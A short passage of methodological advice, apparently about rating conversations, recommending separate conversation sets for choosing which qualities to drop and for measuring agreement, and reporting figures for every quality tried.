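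Researchers who need to drop qualities can avoid most of this inflation by using one set of conversations to decide which to drop and another to measure agreement. They should also publish the figures for every quality they tried, so readers can see what the final score no longer covers.
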